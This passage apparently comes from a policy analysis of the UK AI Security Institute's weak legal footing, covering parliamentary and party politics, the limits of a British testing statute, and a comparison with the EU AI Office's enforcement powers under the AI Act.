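Most of the criticism in Parliament has come from people who want the government to do more about AI. Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, founded the institute, and Burnham praised him for it at the November hearing. Davey complained when British testers lost access. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the few companies that build the most powerful models. In November 2024 Kyle said that a bill would turn developers' voluntary agreements into legal duties and make the institute an arm's-length body, further from ministers. The bill never appeared, and in August 2026 Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* was still urging the government to keep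 its promise.

Reform UK, Nigel Farage's populist party, led most national opinion polls for much of 2025. Its 2024 manifesto had no policy on the institute, so the party's attitude is largely guesswork. The manifesto proposed replacing the leaders of the civil service with political appointees from the private sector, who would change with each government. If a Reform government applied that to the institute's directors, it could choose who approves the institute's reports, even if it never criticized AI testing. The party also wants to repeal Britain's online safety law, which it regards as censorship. The institute has chosen not to work on bias or free speech, which may give such a party less to attack.

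The bill that comes closest, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, wouldn't give the institute legal protection. It mainly concerns the digital security of essential services such as hospitals and utilities. In October the government said it would look at using the bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, but none of the measures it outlined would establish the institute in law or let it demand a model from a company.

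Narayan promised in his October speech to "legislate wherever necessary". He cited the factory inspectors of 1833, four people responsible for thousands of mills, to argue that laws achieve little without expert institutions to enforce them (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). His institute has far more experts, but the 1833 law let the inspectors enter any working mill, and the institute's staff have no comparable right of entry.

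Britain could pass a similar law for AI, perhaps making early access for British testers a condition of selling a model in Britain. But if Washington forbade a developer to comply, the developer would have to break American law or give up the British market, which is about 3% of the world economy. Most developers would probably keep the model out of Britain until the two governments settled the matter. The threat of losing British customers might encourage developers to lobby Washington, which they don't seem to have done publicly in September.

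### Why one majority could undo a British law

No British Parliament can bind the next one, so a new government could repeal an AI testing law by an ordinary majority in the Commons. The House of Lords could delay the repeal for about a year, but by convention it doesn't block promises from the winning party's manifesto. A party can win a Commons majority without winning most of the vote, as Labour did in 2024 when it took 63% of the seats with 34% of the vote.

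Writing a higher threshold into the law wouldn't help much. A 2011 law required two-thirds of all MPs to approve an early election. In October 2019 Boris Johnson's government failed to reach that number. The next day MPs passed a short bill setting an election date, which needed only a simple majority.

A statute would still be worth having. Burnham moved the institute to another department with a fact sheet, and a future prime minister could close it almost as easily. If the institute were established in law, the government would have to justify closing it in both houses, where Davey's successors and rebels in the governing party could speak against it. Until the law was repealed, a court could also enforce any duty to publish.

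### The EU's AI Office

The European Union has given its testers legal powers that Britain's lack. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in 2024 to supervise general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The Commission can demand documents from developers and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026.

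The powers apply only to models that a company puts on the EU market, so they probably wouldn't have covered Mythos 5.1 while only American organizations could use it. The UK institute depends on goodwill, but that goodwill can let it see a model weeks before anyone in Europe can buy it.

The AI Office isn't an independent agency either, because it is part of a Commission department and its officials answer to a commissioner. The AI Act requires national regulators to act independently but has no matching rule for the AI Office. But the EU's treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from national governments, so a populist prime minister in Budapest or Rome can't order the office to drop a case. Such a prime minister also can't change or repeal the AI Act alone, because that takes a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority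 of member governments.

Pressure is more likely to come through the Commission itself, which also conducts the EU's trade talks with the United States. The Trump administration has repeatedly threatened tariffs over European digital rules. An official who wanted to fine an American developer would need approval from superiors who also have to consider European car exports. The AI Act provides one safeguard, a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The office would then have to decide how to respond, and its superiors would find it harder to claim later that they had not been warned.
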